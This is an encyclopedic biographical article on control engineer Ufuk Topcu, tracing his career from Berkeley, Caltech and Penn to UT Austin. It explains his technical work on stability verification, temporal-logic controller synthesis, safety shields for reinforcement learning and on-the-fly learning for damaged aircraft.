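# Ufuk Topcu: a career from control theory to trustworthy autonomous systems

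## Education, appointments and honors

Ufuk Topcu is a professor of aerospace engineering and engineering mechanics at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin), where he directs the Center for Autonomy. He works on autonomous systems, which are machines, such as drones and driverless cars, that choose their actions without moment-to-moment human control. Throughout his career, he has studied how an engineer can know, before such a machine flies or drives, that it will do what its designers require.

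He draws on control theory, formal methods and reinforcement learning. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a changing system by measuring it and feeding corrections back. A car's cruise control, for example, measures the speed, compares it with the set speed and adjusts the throttle. Designers use the theory to work out whether the car will settle at that speed or keep surging. Formal methods come from computer science, and engineers use them to state requirements in logic and prove that a design meets them, or to build a design that does. Such a proof covers every case the mathematical model allows, whereas a test covers only the runs somebody tried. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. It suits situations that nobody specified in advance, though errors can do serious damage when the learner is an aircraft.

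In *Robot Control* (2017), a profile by the Oden Institute, the UT Austin institute for computational science to which he belongs, Topcu gave a reason for combining these fields. "We can't pre-program everything about an autonomous vehicle," he said, but the vehicle is safety-critical and must sometimes respond to events as they happen. Learning lets it respond, while control theory and formal methods provide grounds for trusting the response.

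### Turkey, California and Pennsylvania

Topcu grew up in Turkey, where he earned a place at Bogazici University with a good score on a national examination. He studied mechanical engineering there and graduated with honors. In 2003 he moved to California, where he earned a master's degree in mechanical and aerospace engineering at UC Irvine and then completed a doctorate in mechanical engineering at UC Berkeley in 2008. He told the Oden Institute in 2017 that he knew in theory how a car's engine works, "but I'm much more into the math of things."

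In the Oden Institute's profile *Ufuk Topcu on the Future of Trustworthy Autonomy* (April 14, 2026), Topcu recalled that as an undergraduate he "was drawn early on to the abstract beauty of control theory". He said part of the appeal was stability analysis, feedback and the idea that good design could shape complicated motion. The interest lasted through his doctorate, and he then tried out the ideas on drones. Aerial autonomy, he said, offered "real, high-consequence problems", and the aircraft became "an experimental playground". He came to vehicles through mathematics, which helps to explain why so much of his work concerns methods that apply to many kinds of vehicle.

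His doctoral adviser was almost certainly Andrew Packard. The only direct evidence is the entry *Andrew K. Packard* in Academic Tree, a user-editable genealogy of researchers, which lists Topcu among Packard's graduate students at Berkeley. The two men also wrote together soon after Topcu's doctorate, for instance on *Linearized Analysis versus Optimization-based Nonlinear Analysis for Nonlinear Systems*, a paper for the 2009 American Control Conference. In *Quantitative Local Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, a set of slides from the same year, Packard, Topcu and colleagues thank three Berkeley researchers whom the genealogy also lists as Packard's students. They also thank the Air Force for a grant that ran from May 2005 to April 2008 and paid for tools to certify flight control laws, so certification was a concern of the group while Topcu was still a student in it.

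Packard (1960–2019) was a leading figure in robust control, the design of feedback that keeps working when the engineer's model of the machine is partly wrong. In *Andrew Kelly Packard*, a University of California Academic Senate memorial, the Berkeley engineer Roberto Horowitz credits Packard's dissertation with turning the structured singular value into a practical design tool. Engineers use this value to calculate how much uncertainty of a given form a feedback loop can tolerate. Packard also spent a lot of time on software, which Horowitz thought unusual for a control theorist. With Gary Balas, a co-author of the 2009 slides, he wrote the Robust Control Toolbox, which NASA, Boeing and Airbus use.

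After Berkeley, Topcu was a postdoctoral scholar at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Richard Murray, a professor of control and dynamical systems, supervised him there until 2012. Topcu won an Air Force Young Investigator award that year. Murray later told the Oden Institute that Topcu brought engineering disciplines together, "using his analytical background" to find new approaches to complex, software-controlled systems.

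He then moved to the University of Pennsylvania as a research assistant professor in the Department of Electrical and Systems Engineering. Penn's robotics laboratory, the GRASP Lab, welcomed him on October 11, 2012 in its announcement *New GRASP Faculty Member…Dr. Ufuk Topcu, Research Assistant Professor in ESE*. He stayed in the department until he left for Texas in 2015.

Topcu was at Caltech before he was at Penn. Packard and colleagues give his address in the fall of 2009 as Control and Dynamical Systems at Caltech, and Penn described him as newly appointed three years later. UT Austin's official notice, *Ufuk Topcu Wins Oden Institute Distinguished Research Award* (2021), reverses the two posts, placing him at Penn after Berkeley and only then at Caltech. The error probably began with a stock biography that Topcu's hosts have reprinted for years. It places him at Penn before Texas in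 one sentence and adds in the next that he was a postdoctoral scholar at Caltech until 2012, so a reader could mistake the order of the sentences for the order of events.

### Ranks and chairs at UT Austin

Topcu joined UT Austin as an assistant professor in fall 2015, according to his IEEE Control Systems Society biography. The Oden Institute reported in 2017 that the campus's strengths in many fields had attracted him. Within two years he was supervising more than a dozen doctoral candidates and postdoctoral researchers, and many of the engineers among them were also training in computer science. He had also assigned a full-time laboratory assistant to a group of undergraduates from the university's Women in Aerospace for Leadership and Development program. The students spent a year improving an interface that let a person wearing a sensor helmet steer a miniature drone indoors using only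 their eyes.

He became an associate professor on September 1, 2020 (UT Austin, *Three Faculty Members Promoted in 2020*, 2020). He most likely became a full professor in September 2022 or September 2023. He is not among the three people promoted on September 1, 2021 in UT Austin's *Three ASE/EM Faculty Members Promoted to Professor* (2021), but UT Austin (2024) called him a professor in a notice of January 3, 2024. The month is inferred from the department's 2020 and 2021 promotions, which both took effect on September 1.

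University web pages list three different endowed positions for Topcu because some of the pages are out of date. An endowed position is a title with its own fund, which a university awards in addition to academic rank.

His earliest endowed position with a firm date is the Temple Foundation Endowed Professorship No. 1, which he held in January 2024. The Oden Institute's *Ufuk Topcu*, his profile on the Center for Autonomy's site, still lists that title. The profile also describes him as a current member of a national council that he left in June 2024 and as a recent IEEE Fellow, so it evidently dates from the first half of that year. His present title is the Judson S. Swearingen Regents Chair in Engineering #1, according to UT Austin's *Ufuk Topcu*, the aerospace department's current page. That page puts his council service in the past tense, so it must be later than June 2024.

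The remaining appointment, the W.A. "Tex" Moncrief, Jr. Chair in Computational Engineering and Sciences VI, appears on *Ufuk Topcu*, an undated page of UT Austin's electrical engineering department. Universities usually rank a chair above an endowed professorship, so he probably held the Moncrief chair between the other two, though no dated announcement confirms this.

Topcu also sat on the council of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) from July 1, 2021 to June 30, 2024. The CCC helps American computer scientists agree on long-range research goals and bring them to funding agencies. The Computing Research Association (CRA) appoints the council's 20 members in consultation with the National Science Foundation. Wright (2021), in *CCC Announces New Council Members Starting July 2021*, introduced him as one of five new members. CRA's *CCC Extends Warm Welcome to New Council Members* (2024)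 lists him among the four members whose terms were ending.

### The Center for Autonomy

Topcu's laboratory, the Autonomous Systems Group, is part of the Center for Autonomy, an alliance of research groups within the Oden Institute for Computational Engineering and Sciences. He is a core faculty member of the Oden Institute and of Texas Robotics, the university's robotics program.

According to the Oden Institute's *Center for Autonomy*, the center's main aim is to present a "unified front" that draws strong researchers to Austin and equips them to work on the field's pressing problems. In the 2026 profile, Topcu argued for this arrangement on the grounds that those problems "do not fit neatly in a box". For example, no single discipline covers everything an autonomous car must do at a busy intersection. It has to allow for pedestrians it cannot predict and sensors that miss things, and drive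 enough like a person that its passenger feels comfortable.

In April 2026, the Oden Institute listed eight core groups in the center, led by Topcu, J-P Clarke, Thinh Doan, David Fridovich-Keil, Krishna Kumar, Richard Tsai, Atlas Wang and Renato Zanetti. Fridovich-Keil works on game theory and control, which matter when several machines with different goals share a road or an airspace. Wang's fields include machine learning and computer vision. Tsai specializes in numerical analysis and partial differential equations, and Zanetti in autonomy and inverse problems, which involve inferring hidden causes from measurements. The center's subjects range from air traffic and spacecraft to physics-informed machine learning, in which known physical laws constrain what a model learns.

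The center's own web page lists only five groups: Topcu's group, the Networked Control Systems Lab, the Visual Informatics Group, the CLeAR group and the Nonlinear Estimation and Autonomy Research Group. The profile's count of eight is the better figure for 2026 because the profile is dated and names a leader for every group.

The center also teaches outside the university. Its members run coding clubs for children at the Austin Public Library, and Topcu's group has a partnership with the Del Valle school district. High school interns there build a small autonomous car from scratch over a year. Adam Thorpe, one of the lead instructors, told the Oden Institute that the work includes soldering, 3D design, electronics and motor control programming, and that the students have to make the parts work together.

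### Honors

The IEEE Control Systems Society gave Topcu its Antonio Ruberti Young Researcher Prize in 2020. The annual prize, named after an Italian professor of automatic control, recognizes outstanding research in systems and control by a young researcher. The society chose Topcu for his fundamental work on how to verify and synthesize control systems that are nonlinear, hybrid or learning-enabled. Verification means proving that a design meets its requirements, and synthesis means computing a controller directly from them. A nonlinear system's response is not proportional to its input. A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with abrupt switches, as when a car changes gear, and a learning-enabled system has a component that learned its behavior from data or experience.

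Topcu received the prize, which included $5,000 and a plaque, on December 18, 2020, at a virtual ceremony during the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. In UT Austin's *Ufuk Topcu Recognized by IEEE with Antonio Ruberti Young Researcher Prize* (2020), he thanked Karen Willcox for helping with the nomination and said he would not have received the award without her initiative.

Willcox was the director of the Oden Institute, which gave Topcu its Peter O'Donnell Distinguished Research Award in May 2021. The award goes each year to one of the institute's core faculty for sustained research in computational science and engineering, so it is recognition by close colleagues and less of an outside judgment than the Ruberti Prize. It is worth far more money, with $100,000 paid in four equal yearly installments for research at the institute, to be spent at the winner's discretion. Topcu told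 UT Austin that he planned to use the funds to attract "an increasingly diverse group of students".

He became a Fellow of the IEEE, its highest grade of membership, in the class of 2024. According to UT Austin, the IEEE can promote no more than one in a thousand of its voting members to Fellow each year. His citation, which the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Ufuk Topcu* also gives, is "For contributions to the design and verification of autonomous systems." It is entirely about autonomy, whereas the Ruberti citation four years earlier listed types of control system and mentioned autonomy only as an application.

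The fellowship is his latest entry in *Recent Awards & Honors*, a departmental list at UT Austin. His earliest is a 2017 CAREER award from the National Science Foundation. The list includes 2025 honors for several of his colleagues, but none for him in 2025 or 2026. The 2026 O'Donnell award went to Fridovich-Keil, who leads another of the center's groups.

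## From stability proofs to controllers built from logic: Berkeley, Caltech and Penn

### Proving that an aircraft will recover

A gust or a hard maneuver can push an aircraft out of steady flight, and its flight controller has to bring it back. For small disturbances, engineers use linear analysis to check that the controller can do this, replacing the equations of motion with straight-line approximations around steady flight. The result is strictly valid only for infinitesimally small disturbances. For larger ones, engineers rely mainly on simulations from many starting points.

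In their 2009 slides, Packard and colleagues described how the US Navy lost many early F/A-18 Hornets to an out-of-control motion called the falling leaf mode, which classical linear analysis of the original control laws did not reveal. Revised control laws in the later Super Hornet appear to have fixed the problem. Seiler, Balas and Packard note that the usual checks also do not apply to adaptive controllers, which retune themselves in flight and so make the whole system nonlinear and time-varying.

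At Berkeley, Topcu worked on estimating a system's region of attraction, the set of starting states from which it returns to a given resting state, such as steady flight for an aircraft. A state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the aircraft's pitch rate and angle of attack. Finding the region exactly is hard even when the equations are fully known, so the Berkeley group looked for smaller regions that provably lie inside it.

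The standard tool for this is a Lyapunov function, a formula V that gives every state a number. V is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else, like a measure of leftover energy. Suppose that the states with V ≤ γ, for some number γ, form a bounded region, and that V falls along every motion inside it. A motion that starts in the region cannot leave, because V would have to rise on the way out. V also cannot level off above zero, because between any positive level and γ it falls at no less than some fixed rate, so it passes that level in a finite time. V therefore shrinks to zero and the system comes to rest. This means the whole region lies inside the region of attraction, and proving it does not require solving the equations of motion.

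A system with a single state x shows how such a proof goes. Let its rate of change be x' = −x + x³. Near zero, the term −x dominates and pulls x back. Far from zero, x³ dominates and drives x away. The two terms balance at 1 and −1, so the true region of attraction is everything between those points. Now take V = x². Its rate of change is V' = 2x·x' = −2x²(1 − x²), and for any number c the rate of decrease splits into two parts:

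−V' = 2x²(1 − x²) = 2x²(c − x²) + 2(1 − c)x²

For any c between 0 and 1, the first part cannot be negative wherever x² ≤ c, and the second is positive unless x is zero. V therefore falls throughout that region, and the system recovers from every starting point in it. Setting c = 0.81 covers all starting points within 0.9 of zero, and choosing c closer to 1 extends the proof as near to the true boundary as one likes. Packard and colleagues tested their software on a family of systems with known answers that includes this example. The software found the right region in thousands of cases with up to ten variables.

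With one variable, the split is easy to find by hand. An aircraft model produces polynomials with far too many terms for that, and deciding whether a polynomial ever goes negative is computationally intractable in general once its degree reaches four. Sum-of-squares programming checks an easier condition, whether the polynomial equals a sum of squares of other polynomials. If it does, it can never be negative. For example, 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴ contains a negative term, but it equals half of (2x² − 3y² + xy)² plus half of (y² + 3xy)². Computers can search for these sums with semidefinite programming, an efficient form of optimization over matrices. Seiler and colleagues credit the connection to Pablo Parrilo. The proof for x' = −x + x³ already has the required form, since 2x² and 2(1 − c)x² are both squares. The factor 2x² in front of (c − x²) is called a multiplier, and it restricts the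 claim to the region x² ≤ c.

### Simulations propose, proofs decide

Finding V is the hard part. When V and the multipliers are both unknown, they appear multiplied together, and a computer searching for them can get stuck on a poor answer. In *Local stability analysis using simulations and sum-of-squares programming*, Topcu, Packard and Seiler (2008) used simulations to find good starting points for the search.

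The analyst picks a trial region, such as a ball around the resting state, and simulates the system from many starting points inside it. If any run diverges, the ball is too big and the analyst shrinks it. If every run returns to the resting state, the analyst uses the recorded runs to narrow down the weights in V, a weighted sum of terms such as x², xy and y⁴. Any V that certifies the ball must stay at or below 1 and decrease along the returning runs, and must exceed 1 along runs known to diverge. At each recorded point these conditions are linear inequalities in the weights, so a computer can quickly find weights that satisfy them all. It then takes a random walk through the set of such weights to collect more candidates. If the set is empty, no V of that form can certify the ball.

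Fixing a candidate V for the proof leaves only the multipliers unknown, so sum-of-squares programming can handle the problem. The computer looks for the largest γ for which V provably falls throughout the region V ≤ γ, and then for the largest ball that fits inside that region. It then refines the best candidates by alternately improving the multipliers and V. The simulations only supply candidates, and a bad candidate fails the check. They also show how much the result could still improve, because no proof can cover a starting point from which a simulation diverges.

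Real aircraft differ from their models, so one certificate has to cover a range of possible aircraft. In the 2008 conference paper *Local Stability Analysis For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems Using A Branch-and-Bound Algorithm*, Topcu, Packard, Peter Seiler and Gary Balas studied an aircraft model with five states. Three were the aircraft's pitch rate, angle of attack and pitch angle, and two belonged to the controller that moved the elevator. Two uncertain parameters let nonlinear terms in the equations vary by 10% in either direction. A single V that works for every parameter value tends to certify too small a region, so they divided the square of possible values into nine cells and found a separate V for each. Because the parameters enter the equations linearly, checking the corners of a cell is enough to cover the whole cell. In the full branch-and-bound procedure, the computer repeatedly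 splits the cell with the worst result.

With V of degree four, the certified squared distance from rest was 11.1 in the worst cell and 12.7 in the best. A simulated run diverged at 14.0. The modeled aircraft therefore recovers from every start within 11.1, whatever the parameters, and the true limit lies between 11.1 and 14.0, a gap of about 12% in unsquared distance. With V of degree two, the figure for the worst cell was only 7.3. When Topcu and colleagues added a time delay between controller and aircraft, the degree-four figure fell to 8.3. These distances combine angles, a rotation rate and the controller's internal states, so a flight engineer would still have to translate them into terms a pilot could use.

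A related pitch model in the 2009 slides illustrates how uncertainty reduces the distance that can be certified. Packard and colleagues certified a squared distance of 15.3 when the model was known exactly, but only 7.7 when the mass and center of mass could vary. Runs diverged at 16.1 and 7.9 respectively, which confirms that most of this drop is not due to a weakness of the method. The certified figure fell further, to 4.1, when they also allowed for errors in how the control surfaces produce forces.

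The method can still miss a proof that exists, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. In 2009, Topcu and Packard proved that for systems whose equations have degree three or less, the sum-of-squares problem has a solution whenever linear analysis establishes stability. Their proof constructs a solution, but this solution can certify much less than a full search would. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test, it certified a squared distance of 0.20, while a full search over V of degree two reached 1.57.

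Two further limits are harder to avoid. The equations must be polynomials, so engineers usually have to approximate the aircraft first, and the proof then applies to the approximation. The amount of computation also rises steeply with the number of states. According to Packard and colleagues, testing whether a degree-four polynomial is a sum of squares involves 6 free parameters with two variables and 6,936 with sixteen. For a degree-eight polynomial in sixteen variables, the number is about 11 million. This helps explain why the aircraft examples have four or five states.

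### Computing the controller at Caltech

The Berkeley methods verify existing controllers. At Caltech, Topcu turned to synthesizing controllers, with requirements more complex than returning to a resting state. A driverless car, for example, must reach its destination, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules, and the order of events matters.

Topcu worked on this with Richard Murray and Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who completed a Caltech doctorate on the subject in 2010. They wrote the requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Two examples of LTL requirements are "always, if an obstacle occupies a stretch of lane, the car is not in it" and "eventually, the car reaches the end of the road".

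No car can meet such guarantees in every environment. If obstacles could appear directly in front of the bumper, a collision would be unavoidable. The specifications therefore take the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system meets its guarantees", which makes the problem solvable. Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray stated the limitation in *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning for Dynamical Systems* (2009). When the environment violates an assumption, the car's correct behavior is no longer assured, even though the specification as a whole still counts as satisfied.

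Synthesis then becomes a game between two players. The environment makes whatever moves the assumptions permit to break the guarantees, and the system chooses its moves to keep them. A strategy that beats a hostile environment also works against any other, including real traffic, which is not usually hostile. If a winning strategy exists, the algorithm returns it as a finite automaton, a graph whose nodes are situations and whose edges are the moves to make. If none exists, it returns a starting situation from which the environment can win. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar had shown in 2006 that for a broad class of LTL formulas, a computer can solve this game in time polynomial in the number of states.

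The number of states, however, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten possible values each give 10¹⁰ combinations. An automaton also needs a finite list of states, whereas a car's position and speed vary continuously. The three researchers dealt with this second problem by dividing the continuous states into cells. The planner may send the vehicle from one cell to another only if, from every point in the first, some control input takes it to the second without leaving the two cells. If only part of a cell meets this condition, the algorithm splits the cell.

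For the explosion, they borrowed the receding horizon from control engineering: plan a short way ahead, carry out the plan and plan again on the way. A robot with 100 kilometers to travel may need to plan only the next 500 meters. The danger is that a sensible short plan leads into a dead end. Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray (2010), in *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning*, divided the work among three components:

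1. The goal generator breaks the journey into short problems, each with an intermediate goal closer to the destination.
2. The trajectory planner takes the currently observed state and solves the short problem that starts there, against every permitted move of the environment.
3. The continuous controller steers the vehicle along the resulting plan.

The guarantee for the whole journey depends on an extra condition, called an invariant, that rules out the dead ends. Each short plan starts with the invariant true and must keep it true, so the next plan can always begin. Each plan also brings the vehicle closer to its destination, and because there are only finitely many stages, the vehicle eventually arrives.

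The 2009 paper tested the idea on a simulated vehicle on a straight two-lane road. The vehicle had to avoid obstacles, keep to the right lane unless something blocked it, and reach the end. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues assumed that obstacles would not appear too close to the vehicle, block both lanes side by side, or vanish from the right lane while the vehicle was near them. They put the worst case for a road of length L at 242 × L × 2²ᴸ nodes, or about 8 × 10²¹ for the simulated road of length 30. With a horizon of 2, synthesis took 1,230 seconds on a Pentium 4 computer and produced an automaton of 2,845 nodes. The computer generated 96,796 nodes during synthesis and tended to crash at around 97,500, so without the receding horizon it could not have handled a road longer than 3.

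On an empty road, the vehicle also drove as close as possible to the line between the lanes, so that it could still swerve in time if an obstacle appeared. Nobody had asked for this, but it broke no rule in the specification. To keep the vehicle near the middle of its lane, the researchers would have needed another formula and a finer division of the road. A controller that is correct by construction is guaranteed only to meet its written specification, and people leave out a great deal that they take for granted about driving.

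The procedure was also not fully automatic in 2009. The researchers built the invariant by repeatedly excluding starting situations from which the environment could win, and they had not yet studied disturbances or modeling errors. The 2010 paper added a way to respond to failures caused by a mismatch between the system and its model, and showed a vehicle in an urban setting coping when the environment broke a stated assumption. Requiring one invariant for the whole journey can also rule out achievable tasks. *Online Horizon Selection in Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (2015) eased this restriction with invariants that depend on the current goal, and demonstrated them on a search-and-rescue task.

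### TuLiP and electric cars

The group packaged these methods as free-standing software. *TuLiP*, a paper by Wongpiromsarn, Topcu, Necmiye Ozay, Huan Xu and Murray, describes a Python toolbox with routines for dividing a continuous system into finitely many states, synthesizing a controller from LTL and planning with a receding horizon. TuLiP's *Bibliography* dates the paper to 2011. It also lists a 2012 paper by Petter Nilsson, Ozay, Topcu and Murray that applied temporal logic to fuel balancing, and a 2016 paper on the toolbox by a team that included Ozay and Murray but not Topcu, who had left Caltech by then.

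Topcu also worked on electric car charging with Steven Low, a Caltech professor who studies networks and power systems. If many owners plug in when they get home, their cars add to the evening peak in demand, although most could wait until after midnight. In *Optimal Decentralized Protocol for Electric Vehicle Charging* (2013), Lingwen Gan, Topcu and Low gave a method for spreading the load without a central computer scheduling every car. The utility broadcasts a price-like signal for each time slot, based on expected demand. Each car computes the cheapest schedule that meets its own deadline, with a penalty for departing too far from its previous schedule, and reports back. The utility then updates the signal and the process repeats. Without the penalty, all the cars could choose the same low-priced hours and create a new peak. Gan, Topcu and Low proved that the schedules converge to the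 flattest total demand the cars' needs allow, even if some cars skip rounds or use outdated signals.

### Learning enters at Penn

To use the Caltech work, engineers still had to write adequate assumptions about the environment and supply a model of the system, two demanding tasks. At Penn, Topcu and his colleagues worked on both.

*Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013), by Topcu, Salar Moarref and the Penn computer scientist Rajeev Alur, presents a method for finding missing assumptions about the environment. The first draft of a specification is often impossible to meet because the engineer forgot to rule out some behavior of the environment. The synthesis algorithm can then produce a counter-strategy, a plan by which the environment defeats any controller. The method analyzes that plan and proposes assumptions that would exclude it. An engineer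 still has to judge whether each assumption is true of the real world, since a false one would make the specification solvable but the guarantee worthless.

In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014), Jie Fu and Topcu addressed the case where the system lacks a model of its environment. They treated the environment as random rather than hostile, using a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to various next states with fixed probabilities. The system starts without knowing those probabilities, estimates them from experience, and combines the estimates with an automaton that tracks progress on the LTL requirement. From this it computes a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which it updates as observations accumulate. Fu and Topcu proved that, with high probability, the final policy's chance of meeting the requirement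 comes within a chosen margin of the best achievable. The number of observations needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision demanded. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so the system may violate the requirement while learning.

To prevent such violations, Min Wen, Rüdiger Ehlers and Topcu reversed the order in *Correct-by-Synthesis Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2015). They first synthesized a permissive strategy, which allows many ways of meeting the specification against a hostile environment. The robot then used reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions, so it stayed within the specification from the first step. Shields, which Topcu later helped develop for learning agents, use synthesis in much the same way.

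## Safe learning and the programs that funded it at UT Austin

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu's 2015 method kept a robot within its specification while it learned, but it did not work with function approximation, in which a neural network or similar model estimates the value of situations the robot has never met. The method therefore could not be used for tasks with too many situations to list. In Austin, Topcu and Ehlers avoided this limitation in work with Mohammed Alshiekh and Scott Niekum of UT Austin and Roderick Bloem and Bettina Könighofer of Graz University of Technology. They left the learning algorithm unchanged and added a separate component, called a shield, to keep the agent's actions safe (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). Their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018.

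### How a shield works

To build a shield, an engineer needs a safety specification and an abstract model of the environment. The specification states that something bad must never happen, and it can include timing, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The model is a finite list of situations and everything that might follow each action. It needs no probabilities and can omit details that don't affect safety, but it must allow for anything the real environment can do.

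A computer combines the two into a game between the system and its environment, like those Topcu had used at Caltech. The system loses if it ever violates the specification. The computer then looks for the winning states, from which the system can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. It starts with all the safe states and repeatedly deletes any from which the environment can force the system out of the remaining set. The shield allows only actions that are sure to lead to another winning state. It therefore steps in early, making a car that is heading for a cliff brake while there is still room to stop.

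Alshiekh and colleagues illustrated the method with a 100-liter hot-water tank. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 liters flow in each second, and up to 1 liter per second can flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level and keep that use low.

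The game for this tank has 602 states. Its solution gives a shield that prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. If the valve opens at 93, as much as 6 liters can flow in before it may close again, bringing the level to 99. Opening it at 94 could fill the tank to 100, which the specification forbids. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 liters, because closing it any earlier could let the tank run dry within three seconds. The computer derived the 93 and 4 liter limits, which were not in the specification, from the flow rates and the timing rule.

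The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice. The second arrangement also works with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, engineers have to decide whether to penalize a rejected action or give it the reward its replacement earned. With either rule, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

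Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice is sure to prevent. They also showed that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems still converges with a shield if the agent can observe the shield's state. The shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process, so existing convergence proofs apply.

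They tested shields in four simulated settings, and computing a shield took no more than two seconds in any case for which they gave a time:

- **Grid worlds:** A robot had to visit colored regions in order without hitting walls, lingering on bombs or, in one version, colliding with another robot. Only unshielded robots broke the safety rules. Heavy penalties were a poor substitute for a shield, since a robot trained with them failed to reach the maximum score.
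- **Driving:** A car used a neural network to learn to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of the simulation. With one it never crashed, and it learned faster.
- **Seaquest:** In this Atari game, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented all violations of the safety rules and left the agent's performance unchanged.
- **The water tank:** Agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

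The shields used better information than would be available on a real vehicle. In the grid worlds, the researchers supplied an exact model of the environment. In Seaquest, the agent's only input was the screen, while the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator.

### When the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee depends on the quality of its model and specification. If a faulty pipe delivers 3 liters per second to the water tank and the agent opens the valve at 93 liters, as the shield permits, the tank can overflow before the three seconds are up. As with the Caltech controllers, this still counts mathematically as a win for the system because the environment broke an assumption. Like those controllers, a shield also enforces only the requirements written in its specification.

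Alshiekh and colleagues called the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argued that it was unavoidable. If an action is safe in some situations and dangerous in others, an agent with no prior information can only learn which situations are dangerous by trying the action in them. This is a good argument that safe learning requires some prior knowledge, but it does not help an engineer decide whether a particular model is accurate enough.

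Topcu later relaxed some of the original assumptions. With Ingy Elsayed-Aly, Lu Feng and others, he extended shields to several agents learning at once. A 2023 AAAI paper he co-wrote dealt with partial observability, where the agent's sensors do not reveal everything about its situation. This makes the computation harder, because the shield must allow for every situation the agent might be in. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), which probably comes from Topcu's group, addresses this by building the shield from smaller parts. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the original paper, the multi-agent paper and the AAAI paper.

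These extensions still need a model, and two papers offer ways to get one with less work. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software generates the model from a simulated grid world, so the user doesn't have to write or read it, but the shield inherits any errors in the simulator. As data come in, the shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) enlarges the set of states it treats as safe, and uses separate data to certify the enlarged set. The guarantee holds only with a certain probability and for a restricted class of systems, and the engineer still has to supply an initial safe set.

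### Learning in mid-flight

A damaged aircraft poses a harder version of the problem, because its old model is wrong and there is little time to collect data for a new one. In 2018, the US Department of Defense chose a team led by Topcu to work on this under its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which funds basic research by teams from several disciplines. According to UT Austin's *Ufuk Topcu Leads $7.5 Million Project to Create Truly Autonomous Systems* (2018), the aim was to reduce the number of drones lost in combat to unforeseen failures or damage. The $7.5 million was for the whole team, which included researchers at Northeastern University and the mathematician Charles Fefferman of Princeton.

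Two of the core members were mathematicians at UT Austin. Arie Israel had worked on drawing conclusions from very sparse data, but told the university that the resulting algorithms "take a long time to process data and are inefficient." Rachel Ward designed fast algorithms, but for large amounts of data. The project required fast algorithms that needed little data.

The Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) managed the grant. AFOSR's *Verifiable, Control-Oriented Learning On The Fly* divides the research into three thrusts:

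1. **Learning:** combine data from the current flight with prior knowledge, such as the laws of physics, to put bounds on the errors in the model.
2. **Verification:** determine whether a control strategy can still make progress on the mission without jeopardizing later safety, and estimate the chance of failure.
3. **Joint learning and control:** balance the need to learn how the aircraft now behaves against the risk of losing it. A maneuver that would reveal a lot about the damage may also be dangerous.

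In *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (2020), Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues, including Topcu, developed a method for controlling a vehicle with data from a single short stretch of motion. They assumed a known limit on how sharply the vehicle's response can vary between nearby states, so a measurement in one state also restricts the possible responses nearby. For example, if a drone's acceleration is 2 in one state and can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, then at a distance of 1 it must lie between 1.5 and 2.5.

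The algorithm DaTaReach uses such ranges to compute a region that is certain to contain the vehicle's next state. A companion algorithm, DaTaControl, uses the region to choose the next control input. The vehicle applies this input briefly, takes new measurements and repeats the process. The region shrinks with more data and with prior knowledge, such as the fact that a wheeled robot's motion depends on its heading but not its location.

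In simulations of a wheeled robot, a quadrotor and an aircraft, Djeumou and colleagues found that DaTaControl was generally a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster than earlier methods. It also needed at most a third as many interactions with the system to reach its goal. They proved a bound on how far each choice falls short of the best possible one, but the bound covers only the next step. A choice that is good for the next step can still steer an aircraft toward a state from which it cannot recover, whereas a shield plans ahead to avoid such states.

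Fefferman worked on a simpler system in which it is possible to ask for the best strategy of all. Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics in a Bounded Parameter Range*, studied a particle on a line whose position q changes according to

dq = (aq + u) dt + dW

Here u is the control, dW is random noise, and a is a fixed number that the controller does not know. When a is large and positive, the particle moves rapidly away from zero unless the control pushes it back. The cost is the total of q² + u² over a fixed period, so it rises both when the particle strays from zero and when the controller pushes hard. Regret measures how much worse a strategy does than an opponent who knows a. One version of regret is the difference between their expected costs. The goal is to minimize the worst-case regret.

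Carruth and colleagues proved that the best strategy is to act as if *a* could take only finitely many values, each with a particular probability, even though it could be anything within a known range. The regret of this strategy reaches its maximum at exactly those values. Because this strategy has the lowest average cost over them, any other strategy must do at least as badly at one or more of them, so its worst-case regret cannot be lower. The hard part of the proof is showing that such a set of values always exists.

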